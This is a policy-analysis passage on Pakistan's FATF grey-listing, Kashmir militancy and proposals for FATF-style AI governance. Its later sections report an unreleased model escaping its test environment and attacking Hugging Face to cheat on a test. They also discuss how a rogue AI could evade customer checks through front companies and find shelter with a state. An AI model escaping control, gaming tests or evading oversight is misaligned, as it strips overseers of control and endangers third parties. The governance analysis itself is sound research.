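Militant violence in Kashmir fell steeply between 2018 and 2025, which is consistent with Pakistan having cut off LeT and JeM. But the listing can't explain much of the fall because of when it happened, and India was taking many measures in Kashmir that would have reduced violence anyway. In April 2025, two and a half years after Pakistan left the grey list, gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, which reopened the argument over whether Pakistan's crackdown had lasted.

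### Violence in Kashmir, year by year

Most of the figures come from the Indian government. The police in Jammu and Kashmir keep separate counts of attacks that militants start and "encounters", in which a search or patrol leads to a fight. Net infiltration is the home ministry's estimate of how many militants crossed from the Pakistani side and got through.

| Year | Attacks started by militants | Civilians killed | Security personnel killed | Militants killed | Net infiltration |
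|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 228 | 55 | 91 | – | 143 |
| 2019 | 153 | 44 | 80 | 157 | 138 |
| 2020 | 126 | 38 | 63 | 221 | 51 |
| 2021 | 129 | 41 | 42 | 180 | 34 |
| 2022 | 125 | 31 | 32 | 187 | 14 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 | 30 | 73 | 0 (to June) |
| 2024 | – | 26 | 31 | – | – |
| 2025 | 12 | 28 | 16 | 46 | – |

The 2018 row comes from a ministry reply to the lower house of parliament, Lok Sabha (2023), and the next five from a similar reply reproduced in Security Risks' *Security Situation in Jammu and Kashmir and Ladakh* (2024). Home Minister Amit Shah gave the deaths for 2024, according to Greater Kashmir. His figure of 85 incidents that year does not belong in the first column because it probably includes encounters. The 2025 militant deaths are from Kashmir Life's *In 2025, 46 Militants Killed in 35 Incidents Across Jammu Kashmir*, and the other 2025 figures are from *Securing the Nation*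 (2026), a paper by the Indian government's press office, PIB. The infiltration estimates up to 2021 are from the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Cross Border Infiltration in J&K* (2022).

Violence in Jammu and Kashmir was near a peak when the listing began. India lost 47 security personnel there in 2014, according to Lok Sabha (2019), and almost twice as many in 2018. Violence had risen after Indian forces killed Burhan Wani, a popular young militant commander, in July 2016. IndiaSpend's *As 7 Hindu Pilgrims Die, 164% Rise In Terror-Related Civilian Deaths* (2017) counted 51 security personnel killed in the year before his death and 98 in the year after. Some decline from 2018 was likely regardless of what the FATF did.

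Other counts differ from the police figures, sometimes by a lot. India's National Crime Records Bureau recorded 157 attacks in 2019, 112 in 2020, 164 in 2021, 195 in 2022 and 29 in 2023, according to Kashmir Life's *117 Civilians Killed in 657 Terror Attacks in Jammu Kashmir*. The highest count is for 2022, the year the FATF declared Pakistan's plans complete. The South Asia Terrorism Portal (SATP), which compiles its data from news reports, counted 86 civilian deaths in 2018 against the government's 55. Its counts for the next three years, 42, 33 and 36, are closer to the official ones (SATP, 2022).

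The best check from outside India is the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden, which counts conflict deaths worldwide. UCDP's *India* describes an escalation from 2015 to 2018 and a decline since. By its count, deaths in 2024 were the lowest since 1989, and they fell slightly further in 2025. The overall fall is therefore real, although the yearly numbers vary by source.

The yearly attack figures do not track the FATF's pressure. Attacks fell by a third in 2019, when Pakistan was missing its deadlines, then stayed between 125 and 129 a year from 2020 to 2022, while the courts were convicting LeT's leaders. The largest drop, of nearly two-thirds, came in 2023, after the pressure had ended. The convictions may have taken two or three years to have an effect, but an effect that delayed is hard to tell apart from no effect.

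Infiltration is more likely to show an effect, because militants cannot easily cross a heavily guarded line without the Pakistani army at least tolerating it. Estimated infiltration fell from 138 in 2019 to 51 in 2020, the year of Saeed's first convictions. But attempts had been falling since before the listing. A ministry report quoted by ThePrint gives 419 attempts in 2017, 328 in 2018, 216 in 2019 and 99 in 2020.

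The estimates are uncertain. Attempts roughly halved between 2017 and 2019 while the number of militants who got through barely changed, so either their success rate roughly doubled or the ministry's estimate is largely guesswork. A later reply reproduced by Security Risks also gives a different figure, 141, for the number who got through in 2019.

### Other reasons for the fall

In August 2019 India revoked the autonomy of its part of Kashmir, cut off communications and set curfews. It kept restrictions in place until February 2021 and has imposed shorter ones since. ACLED, a research organisation that records political violence, attributes most of the decline in violence to this clampdown. ACLED's *In Jammu and Kashmir, new risks for security forces and civilians* (2026) adds that the same methods are likely to breed resentment, so low violence does not show that support for separatism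 has faded.

The Indian and Pakistani armies also renewed their ceasefire along the Line of Control, the de facto border in Kashmir, in February 2021. India's army had long complained that Pakistani posts fired on Indian patrols to cover militants crossing the line. SCO RATS's *Terrorist activity in Jammu and Kashmir in the first half of 2024* (2024), a bulletin from a counter-terrorism body to which both countries belong, linked the lower infiltration to peace on the border. The ceasefire may explain the fall from 51 to 34 and then 14, but it came too late to explain the larger fall in 2020, to which the pandemic probably contributed.

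New names make it harder to say who carried out the attacks. The Resistance Front (TRF) and the People's Anti-Fascist Front appeared after India ended Jammu and Kashmir's special status in 2019. Indian officials say they are fronts for LeT and JeM respectively. The names are secular and sound local, which would help Pakistan argue that the revolt is home-grown. Indian officials also say that LeT adopted the TRF name to escape the FATF's scrutiny. If they are right, the listing led LeT to change its name but not to stop fighting, and counting only the attacks made under LeT's own name would show a false decline.

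India's home ministry and its diplomats cite the same violence for different purposes. The ministry wants voters to credit its policy for the fall in violence, and PIB's paper credits that policy at length, mentioning the FATF only as a diplomatic success. The diplomats want foreign governments to believe that Pakistan has not changed. Both could be right if militants kept trying and Indian forces kept stopping them. But Indian officials who cite zero infiltration in early 2023 and also say that Pakistan is pouring men into Kashmir are making claims that are hard to reconcile.

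### Fewer attacks, more deaths in each

Militants killed about one civilian for every four attacks in 2018 and more than two per attack in 2025. The Pahalgam attack accounted for 26 of that year's 28 civilian deaths. ACLED found that three attacks caused half of all civilian deaths over the past three years. It argues that tighter security made it hard to track and kill chosen individuals, so militants turned to shooting at gatherings, which takes less planning and only has to succeed occasionally.

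Militant activity also shifted to Jammu, the mostly Hindu southern part of the territory, whose share rose from 5 per cent in 2018 to over 60 per cent by 2025. Jammu has mountains and forests to hide in, and India had moved troops from there to its border with China after clashes in 2020 and 2021. In ACLED's data on armed clashes, Indian forces killed about five militants for each man they lost in 2019, but only three in 2025. Indian officials attribute this to better trained and better equipped fighters from Pakistan. RSIS's *India*, a review by a Singapore research institute, also noted a surge of incidents in Jammu in 2024 despite the Indian government's claims of improvement, although violence was lower than in the mid-2010s.

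ACLED dates the change of tactics to late 2022 and connects it with General Asim Munir, who took over Pakistan's army that November and has been much more hostile to India than his predecessor. Pakistan had left the grey list a month earlier. Either the new army chief or the end of FATF pressure could have led the army to loosen its control, and the Kashmir data cannot show whether one or both did.

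Researchers often describe Pakistan's support for militants as something it can increase or reduce as needed. Attacks fell in 2023, which suggests the army did not fully restore that support once the FATF was satisfied. ACLED thinks the present low level of attacks suits Pakistan, which has serious insurgencies in its west and wants a quiet eastern border without giving up the Kashmir cause. If ACLED is right, Pakistan is keeping the groups in reserve. They are less active than in 2018, but Pakistan has not dismantled them, as the FATF's plan implied it would.

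### What the UN and the United States reported

In its annual country-by-country report on terrorism for 2018, the US State Department said that Pakistan had failed to significantly limit LeT's and JeM's fund-raising, recruitment and training. In the report for 2019, it credited Pakistan with modest steps against terrorist financing and with restraining the groups from large attacks on India after the Pulwama bombing. In the report for 2020, it credited Pakistan with further steps but objected that Azhar and Sajid Mir were still not facing trial. Pakistan convicted Mir in 2022.

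The State Department saw more restraint as the listing went on, though it also wrote that the groups could still operate from Pakistan. Washington had reason to be generous in 2019 and 2020, when it needed Pakistan's help to reach an agreement with the Taliban, but just as much reason to be strict, because it had proposed the listing. The department's reports give no figures for the groups' income.

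A second source is the UN's monitoring team, a group of experts who advise the Security Council's sanctions committees. In 2020 it reported that about 800 LeT fighters and 200 from JeM were stationed with the Taliban in Nangarhar, a province of eastern Afghanistan. In May 2022, a month before the FATF found Pakistan's action plans substantially complete, the team reported that JeM ran eight training camps in Nangarhar and that LeT ran three in Nangarhar and neighbouring Kunar.

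The team has no investigators of its own in such places and relies on what governments tell it, usually without naming them. Much of the 2020 information came from the then Afghan government, which was hostile to Pakistan. The claim about camps in 2022 came from an unnamed member state, at a time when India chaired the relevant sanctions committee. The claims could still be true, in which case some of the groups' training took place where Pakistan's new laws did not apply, and the FATF's action plan would not have covered it.

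Nobody has published a reliable estimate of LeT's income before and after the listing. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because the FATF was trying to stop the flow of money. Attacks cost little (roughly 3 million rupees was traced to the Mumbai financiers), so a group could lose most of its income and still pay for a few gunmen. Keeping up schools, clinics and a large staff of preachers would be much harder.

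### A party in place of a charity

Saeed's followers began moving into politics before the listing. They founded the Milli Muslim League in 2017, but Pakistan's election commission refused to register it, and in April 2018 the United States declared it another name for LeT. Its candidates ran in that year's election on another party's ticket. A new party, the Pakistan Markazi Muslim League, ran under its own name in the February 2024 election, 16 months after Pakistan left the grey list. Saeed's son Talha lost by a huge margin in Lahore, and the party won no seats in the National Assembly.

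The PMML denies any connection with Saeed's banned organisations, but Indian intelligence officials call it a front. Nanjappa (2026), in *India to corner Pakistan at FATF with evidence of terrorists roaming freely*, quotes them as saying that Pakistan is repeating with the party the mistake it made with JuD, and that the party lets LeT's men appear in public as politicians. In June 2026 the head of its Islamabad branch attended the funeral of a former cricketer's brother with Talha Saeed and Saifullah Kasuri, whom the officials describe as LeT's deputy. The officials are unnamed and have a clear interest in making the accusation, but the evidence of the party's association with these men does not depend on their word. Kasuri told a party rally in Punjab in May 2025 that India's accusations over Pahalgam had made him famous.

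Like JuD, a party can collect donations, hold rallies, run relief work and recruit young men, and its registration with the election commission protects it in a way that JuD's charity status no longer could. If the PMML belongs to LeT, the authorities should be freezing its bank accounts under the sanctions order of 2019, but neither the UN nor Pakistan has listed it.

Kasuri's presence suggests that the party had not broken with LeT's armed wing. A break would have been a good sign, since governments elsewhere have ended armed campaigns by letting militants stand for election, and electoral politics could draw LeT's members away from fighting in Kashmir. Pakistani officers discussed this kind of "mainstreaming" for years. C. Christine Fair, an American political scientist who has studied LeT's own publications, argues that the army also values the group at home because its preachers oppose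 the militants who attack the Pakistani state. If so, the army would have good reason to keep the movement together under a new name.

### Pahalgam and Muridke

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 25 tourists, mostly Hindu men, and a local Muslim in a meadow near Pahalgam. TRF claimed the attack that day and again the next, then withdrew the claim on 26 April. India blamed LeT and said Pakistan was behind the attack. Pakistan denied any part, and its prime minister offered to join a neutral investigation, but India did not take up the offer.

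The monitoring team's July 2025 report shows how little outsiders could establish. One government told the team that the attack could not have happened without LeT's support, and another said that TRF and LeT were the same group. A third, presumably Pakistan, rejected both views and called LeT defunct. The United States sided with India that month and added TRF to its terrorist list as a front for LeT. Pakistan replied that it had dismantled LeT and that the investigation was inconclusive.

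TRF's two claims of responsibility are the best evidence against LeT that does not come from India, and TRF withdrew them only when an Indian military response looked likely. LeT was therefore probably involved. This does not establish whether anyone in the Pakistani state ordered or knew of the attack, and India has not published evidence that would.

India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir on 7 May, starting four days of the most intense fighting between the two countries in decades. One target was the campus at Muridke, LeT's old headquarters. Pakistan said India had hit a mosque and a government education complex there, killing three people.

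The funeral somewhat weakened Pakistan's account. Hafiz Abdur Rauf, whom the United States had sanctioned in 2010 as a leader of LeT's charity, led the prayers at a campus that the government had officially controlled since 2008. Uniformed army officers stood behind him. The army's spokesman described him as a preacher and a member of the PMML.

India also bombed JeM's headquarters, a seminary in Bahawalpur. Punjab's government had announced a takeover of the seminary in February 2019, on the same day the FATF publicly named the groups it was concerned about. A statement in Azhar's name after the strike said that ten members of his family had died there. JeM's own account is hard to reconcile with a takeover that removed the group from the premises.

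A week after the strikes, a Pakistani federal minister visited Muridke and promised that the government would rebuild the mosque. This is an ordinary public expense if the campus really is a government school complex, but if LeT runs it, the state is paying for LeT's buildings, as Punjab did with its grants to the campus after 2008. Indian newspapers reported in September 2025 that LeT had cleared the ruins, was rebuilding with state money and hoped to finish by February 2026. The reports relied on Indian intelligence and also cited a video of a man they identified as an LeT commander in front of the building work. The minister's promise makes some rebuilding likely, but it does not show who will use the buildings.

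In another attack, on 10 November 2025, a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi. ACLED notes that the Indian government played the attack down, even after reports that the handlers might have been in Pakistan.

### Donations by telephone

In August 2025 Indian newspapers, citing intelligence sources, reported that JeM was raising 3.91 billion rupees (about $14 million) to build 313 new centres. They also reported that supporters were sending money through digital wallets (accounts run from a mobile phone), some of them in the names of Azhar's relatives. India's state broadcaster repeated the claim about wallets in News On AIR's *FATF Warns Pakistan* (2025). No independent source has confirmed the sums.

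The method is plausible, because software that looks for names on a sanctions list would miss a wallet in a relative's name. It is also riskier than cash, because a Pakistani wallet is tied to a national identity number and leaves a record of every payment. If India's information is as detailed as the reports suggest, Pakistan's central bank could check it quickly. Pakistan has not published the result of any such check.

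In a July 2025 report, the FATF described how terrorists use online marketplaces and payment services. It gave the example of the Pulwama bombers, who had bought aluminium powder for their explosive online. The report also noted that some governments finance or otherwise support terrorist groups, but did not name Pakistan. At its June 2026 plenary, the FATF approved a further publication on fund-raising through social media and messaging apps (FATF 2026).

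The same plenary changed the FATF's rule on asset freezes so that sanctions do not block humanitarian aid. The change follows Security Council resolutions and will help honest charities, but Pakistan will need to apply it carefully because the front organisations there ran ambulances and relief camps.

### The campaign to put Pakistan back on the list

India has sought to have Pakistan relisted since the Pahalgam attack. In June 2025 the FATF condemned the attack and said that such violence could not occur without money and ways to move it, but did not say who had funded the attack. IANS reported in *FATF warns Pakistan, says exit from 'greylist' not gives it immunity* that the FATF's president, Elisa de Anda Madrazo, said that October that a country that has been on the grey list "is not bulletproof against the actions of criminals".

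She was answering an Indian television channel's question about the digital wallets, according to a reporter's post carried by LatestLY (2025), and she invited every delisted country to keep up its work. Indian headlines called her answer a warning to Pakistan, but it was milder than that. She confirmed that Pakistan was still in follow-up, which is routine for a country that has left the list.

In June 2026 the FATF plenary added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list but not Pakistan. It also chose an Indian official, Vivek Aggarwal, as vice-president for the year from July. Aggarwal had once led India's delegation, and his appointment caused some alarm in Pakistan. Pakistan's state television asked an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, about it. The analyst replied that no president or vice-president can move a country onto or off the list (RUSI's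 *No vice president can add a country to the FATF Grey List* (2026)), which is correct under the FATF's rules.

Ten days after that plenary, India's ambassador to the UN, P. Harish, defended the FATF at an event India held jointly with France. He said attempts to question its credibility "often reflect fear of scrutiny". He did not name Pakistan, but Prokerala's *India backs FATF, rebuts Pakistan's attacks on anti-terror financing body* (2026) took Pakistan to be the target, because it has accused the FATF of serving as a political weapon. The Indian foreign minister's 2021 remark that India had kept Pakistan on the list weakens India's case, because it makes the FATF look less technical and impartial.

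Before the plenary of 28–30 October 2026, Indian diplomats lobbied other delegations for support, according to Nanjappa. A foreign ministry spokesman said only that terrorist financing and cross-border terrorism had to be "held accountable" (Prokerala's *Terror financing, cross-border terrorism need to be held accountable* (2026)). At the meeting, India accused Pakistan of going back on its promises about UN-listed terrorists, and named Saeed as well as Azhar. It dismissed the larger reward for Azhar, whose whereabouts remain disputed, as being for show. Akila News, a Gujarati newspaper, reported that several countries supported India's call for close monitoring, but did not name them.

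The president, Giles Thomson of Britain, took questions on the last day. According to Akila News, he replied that Pakistan was in contact with the APG, which would carry out Pakistan's next mutual evaluation. In the Hindustan Times's summary, his position was that Pakistan was taking measures against terrorist financing. He seems to have described the normal procedure, in which the regional body follows a delisted country until its next evaluation, and to have left India's accusations to that evaluation. Neither account suggests that he had examined India's evidence and rejected it.

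The plenary did not relist Pakistan. As of early December 2026, Pakistan is on neither the grey list nor the black list.

India lacks the American and European sponsorship that was decisive in Pakistan's 2018 listing. ACLED notes that Pakistan's standing has since risen because it has mediated in the Iran war, which makes an American nomination less likely. India could make the nomination alone, but its evidence comes largely from its own intelligence services, and a few members friendly to Pakistan could block the motion.

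The FATF also has no quick way to test India's allegations. Its follow-up after a delisting deals mainly with laws and institutions, while it is up to police and intelligence agencies to establish whether Talha Saeed's party is LeT under another name and who is using the campus at Muridke. The APG's assessors could raise these questions, but under the FATF's calendar they may not visit until 2029.

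## Proposals for AI rules modelled on the FATF

No international body can list a state for sheltering a rogue AI. Since 2023 several researchers have proposed bodies modelled on the FATF to judge how well states regulate AI. The FATF's system has four parts: a written standard (the 40 Recommendations), peer assessment by officials from other countries, a public list, and private firms, such as banks, whose caution makes being listed costly. In late 2026 AI has many national rules and private firms that could fill the banks' role, but no common standard, peer assessment or international list.

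### The four parts in late 2026

The European Union has its AI Act, China has rules for generative AI services, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a set of principles. But FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes*, which the plenary agreed in October 2025, found no "consistent or enforceable global standard" for regulating AI. No common test for the most capable models exists yet, but NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes one to a new UN forum, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure.

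Nobody assesses countries' AI rules the way the APG's assessors examined Pakistan in October 2018. The nearest equivalent is a ranking by researchers, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which sorts countries into tiers, for example on their rules for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). A country reaches tier B by having any policy specific to agents. The top tier also requires rules on permissions, human oversight and traceability, and evidence that regulators have acted. This resembles the FATF's distinction between technical compliance and effectiveness. But the study relies on public searches for at least some of its measures, and no government has to respond to its grades.

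The closest thing to a public list like the FATF's comes from the United States, which controls exports of the most advanced AI chips. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that destinations willing to accept safety and security conditions would have got access to chips. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the replacement requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned customers. The United States drew up this list alone, out of concern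 about China's access to chips rather than how safely the five countries run AI.

Chip makers and cloud companies are AI's counterparts to the correspondent banks. They operate from a small number of countries, so together they could cut off a state more thoroughly than banks cut off Pakistan, but they have less reason to do so voluntarily. A bank loses little by dropping a Pakistani exporter, while a new data centre is worth a great deal to the company that equips it. A similar list for AI would therefore probably need the force of law.

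### Certifying states

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) contains the most detailed design. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave each state to regulate its own companies. Assessors would check whether a state had put agreed minimum standards into law and could enforce them. They would probably judge this against a set of outcomes like the FATF's 11.

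Under the proposal, a certified state would license the training of models above a computing threshold (for example, 10^24 operations), the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. A data centre could not sell computing power to an unlicensed firm, and would have to report customers who were training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Of these rules, those for data centres are the most relevant to a rogue AI, because it has to run on someone's computers.

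Certification would matter because access to markets would depend on it. Members would refuse to import products with AI from an uncertified country anywhere in their supply chain, and could also refuse to sell that country advanced chips. Its software exporters would lose sales and have good reason to lobby their government to comply. Aviation already works this way. The US Federal Aviation Administration checks whether other governments supervise their airlines to the standards of the UN's aviation agency, and can keep a country's airlines out of the United States if its government does not.

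Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which a state must write these trade bans into its own law to keep its certificate. Normally a government has to choose to punish a rule-breaker and accept the losses that follow. Under this version the bans would apply by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left, and that software is harder to control at a border than physical goods.

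The proposal by Trager and colleagues resembles the FATF in how it assesses states, but its penalty, a trade ban, is much harsher than grey-listing. Every state would also be outside the certified AI market until it passed its assessment, whereas a state is in good standing with the FATF until the plenary lists it. Many poor countries could not afford a capable AI regulator, so the organisation would monitor companies for any government that asked.

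The change of starting position would also change the effect of a consensus rule. The FATF's rule makes it hard to list a state, but if the AI organisation needed consensus to certify a state, a single hostile neighbour could block certification. Trager and colleagues name consensus as one of several possible voting rules and do not choose between them.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) compares four kinds of international body and uses the FATF as a precedent for the kind that would set standards and possibly monitor compliance. It says many states outside the FATF adopt its standards because they believe doing so is in their own interest. This explanation fits Pakistan poorly, since its progress came mostly under threat. The two papers share three authors, so they are not independent endorsements of the FATF model.

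No certifying organisation exists three years later. The United States has tried the export half of the idea on its own. Under a rule of October 2024, it could approve foreign data centres in advance to receive chips without a licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country had to assure Washington that the technology would be "safe and secure". This made the host government answer for private activity on its soil, as the FATF did with Pakistan.

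### Customer checks on computing providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the United States require cloud companies to establish who their customers are, as banks must. The requirement would apply to customers buying enough computing power to train a frontier model. The provider would find out who owned the customer and what the computing was for, watch for use that did not match the stated purpose, and report high-risk cases to the government. One suggested warning sign was that the customer came from a country on the FATF's black list, so a listing over money laundering would also affect access to AI.

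Cloud computing suits this kind of control because a provider can cut off access at any time, while nobody can recall an exported chip. The provider also bills by the hour for each chip, so it can estimate a customer's computing use without reading the customer's data.

Egan and Heim also drew warnings from banking. From 1972 until 1985, American banks largely ignored a reporting law, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers then began splitting their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could likewise split a project among several cloud companies, and American antitrust law may limit how much information those companies can share with each other.

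A footnote in their paper warns that a rogue AI might behave like a computer worm and seek computing power to copy itself, so providers should make sure that their customers are legitimate legal entities. This check would stop an AI that tried to open an account in its own name, but not one that worked through a front company, and LeT's charities show how long a lawful front can last. A rogue AI that only needed to run would also probably stay below the threshold, because running a model takes far less computing power than training one.

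*Beyond Training* (2026) finds the FATF regime a closer analogue for overseeing AI in use than drug-safety or aviation reporting. It argues that banks already check customers at enormous scale, and that international coordination, including the FATF's mutual evaluations, contains evasion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that financial rules work through banks, whereas an organisation that owns its chips does not need an intermediary. An AI operator can use a private data centre to avoid cloud companies, much as Pakistanis could use hawala to avoid banks.

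American regulators have taken up customer checks piecemeal. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. Gilbert + Tobin's *The long arm of US AI regulation reaches through the cloud* noted that the draft included powers to bar individuals or whole countries, which would have come close to a blacklist for computing. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the proposal as not enacted.

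Later rules attach the checks to chip exports. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires Chinese buyers of certain advanced chips to screen remote users and keep out barred parties. The November 2026 rule goes further by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to any country if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million points on an American measure of chip performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. BIS (2026), the Commerce bureau that issued the rule, said it aimed to stop companies evading chip controls through data centres in third countries. To comply, a data centre in Malaysia has to know who owns its customers, much as a bank does.

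### What the FATF says about AI

The FATF's own work on AI is about criminals who use it. Its horizon scan describes fraudsters who faked a video conference with senior executives and got a company's finance chief to transfer $25 million. Other criminals combined stolen identity documents to create fake identities that passed banks' facial recognition checks.

The scan also describes scenarios, some drawn from real cases. In one, AI agents move small sums through a series of accounts when the risk is lowest. In another, a sanctions-evasion specialist uses AI to rank the best routes through countries with weak controls. The scan warns that criminals could use bots to find such countries in the FATF's own mutual evaluation reports, which are meant to press governments into reform.

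The scan describes "fully automated laundering pipelines" with minimal human oversight, which is the closest it comes to a rogue AI, but criminal organisations set these pipelines up. It does not treat an AI system as a party whose assets a state must freeze, or suggest listing a state for its AI rules. The FATF relies instead on an existing Recommendation, under which banks and similar firms must assess the risks of new technologies. Its July 2026 report on cryptocurrencies takes the same approach. AML Intelligence (2026) summarised that report as finding that criminal misuse of AI was "growing at scale" in fraud, hacking and money laundering.

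### Objections and replies

Few countries have companies that build frontier AI, and the leading ones are the United States and China. A listing works on a state that needs foreign firms more than they need it, and neither country is in that position. The FATF has had similar trouble with a large country. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, and the suspension was still in place in 2025 (FATF, 2025), but Russia is not on its black list.

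However, a state could host an AI that it did not build. Trager and colleagues note that far more actors can run an advanced model than can create one, and that determined states can steal models. A state that sheltered a rogue AI might therefore have no AI industry and depend on imported chips, so a listing could hurt it. The objection still holds for the two countries where a rogue AI is most likely to originate.

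Another objection is that strong states would write the rules to suit themselves. At the G7 summit in June 2026, Google DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, called for a US-led standards body that would cooperate with other democracies. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged the leaders to agree, provided that governments and civil society took part and the standards had force. It cited the FATF as a precedent, claiming that non-compliance "meant blacklisting in the financial markets". But non-compliance did not always lead to blacklisting, and Pakistan avoided the black list.

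Supporters of a US-led body disagree about whether to include China. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI favoured including it. PYMNTS, a payments news site, described a rival plan that would exclude China and concentrate on cyber operations, bioterrorism and intelligence. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* doubts that even American allies would accept an industry-funded US body as the judge of international standards. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) also treats dominance by technologically advanced countries as a problem, and looks to the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure for a remedy.

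Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for the most advanced AI states while giving others a voice, and would accept a small founding group that expanded later. The FATF also grew from a small group, and Pakistan met most of its demands despite complaints of bias. But the FATF's main members broadly agreed that money laundering was bad, whereas Trager and colleagues admit that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than they did on nuclear power or aviation.

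The lack of an agreed standard is harder to answer. An assessor can check a bank's files to see whether it identified a customer, but has no comparable record showing that an AI system is safe. Trager and colleagues suggest agreeing on the organisation first, within six months of a summit, and starting with tests that need little secret knowledge, such as whether a model will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack. Governments could also begin with paperwork rules, such as licences and customer checks, which are easier to assess and closer to what the FATF did.

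Standards for AI also go out of date quickly. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model of a given ability falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that cost $50 million to train in 2023, Egan and Heim's figure for GPT-4, would cost under $2 million in 2026. A threshold based on the original cost would soon miss equally capable models.

Even a good standard may change little in practice. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) describe two common ways certification fails. The holder does not do what the certificate implies, or the programme misses its goal. Pakistan's little-used law against terrorist financing was an example of the first, and the FATF took more than twenty years to start grading results as well as laws.

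Peer assessment would be more sensitive for AI than for banking. An official who inspects an AI company might learn how to build its models, whereas reading Pakistan's files on money brokers would not help an official make a rival country richer. Trager and colleagues would therefore leave inspection to each country's own regulator. That would protect trade secrets, but the international assessors would then depend heavily on what the state chose to show them, as the APG's assessors did in Pakistan.

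Trager and colleagues' proposal covers only civilian AI, and many national laws have similar exemptions for military systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence because governments often do not publish the rules, so a researcher cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one. Trager and colleagues defend their civilian focus by arguing that the serious risks will probably appear first in private companies, and that civilian rules could be a testing ground for military ones. This argument is reasonable for accidents and misuse, but much weaker for a state that shelters a dangerous AI on purpose, because the state would most likely keep it in a military or intelligence programme, where a civilian assessor could not go.

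## Financial pressure on a state that shelters a rogue AI

Suppose that governments had set up an AI counterpart of the FATF and then found a state sheltering a rogue AI. Listing that state, as the FATF listed Pakistan, would reduce the danger only if six things were true:

1. The host needs the world economy more than it values the AI.
2. Other states can write their demand as items that an outsider can check.
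3. The host is able to restrain the AI.
4. The AI depends on resources that the host or the financial system controls.
5. Partial compliance lowers the danger.
6. There is enough time.

Nobody seems to have published this argument in full, so the six premises and the judgements on them are original analysis. If each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be only about a quarter. The premises are not really independent, and pressure might do some good even if one of them failed, but the argument still relies on many premises being true together.

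No government is publicly known to shelter a rogue AI. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to cheat on a test. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as this one did, and a true rogue AI, which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. OpenAI seems not to have learned that its model was involved until several days after Hugging Face reported the attack. A government could be just as slow to notice a rogue AI on its territory.

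### What a rogue AI would gain from a host

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power supply, factories and robots. It could survive in one region with only some of them. Without a protector, an AI would have to rent or steal its computers and compete for them with companies that can run similar models openly.

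*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, a forum post, points out that hiding, self-improvement and gathering resources interfere with each other. A large training run, for example, would make an escaped AI easier to find. The post suggests that an AI that partnered with a billionaire would have an advantage. A state could offer more than a billionaire, because it can run a data centre as a military secret and refuse foreign requests to inspect it.

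*What if Agent-4 breaks out* compares several fictional scenarios. In one, an escaped AI contacts the US president with demands, perhaps for computing power, wealth and political influence. Fiction is not evidence, but these demands resemble what LeT had in Pakistan: premises, money, a legal front and safety from foreign courts.

A state that sheltered a rogue AI might get cheap skilled labour, help with research or a team of hackers. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, many countries make it a crime to pay or assist rogue AIs, while others welcome the extra workers. The scenario has about 100,000 rogue copies at large by November 2026. No such population is publicly known, so the timing looks wrong, but the split between governments is plausible. As with armed groups, a state could also host a rogue AI out of weakness, for instance if the AI rented computers there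 under a false identity.

### The host's need for the world economy

Pakistan's case partly supports the premise that financial pressure could make a state act against a rogue AI it shelters. Grey-listing probably cost Pakistan a few billion dollars. That loss and the threat to its IMF loan were enough to make Pakistan imprison LeT's leaders, but not to make it dismantle the militant groups or arrest JeM's leader.

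A state would find a useful AI harder to give up than LeT, because the AI could earn money for its host. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that North Korea has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, and suggests that an unleashed AI might use the same tactics on a larger scale. A host whose AI brought in a few billion dollars a year could ignore a grey-listing.

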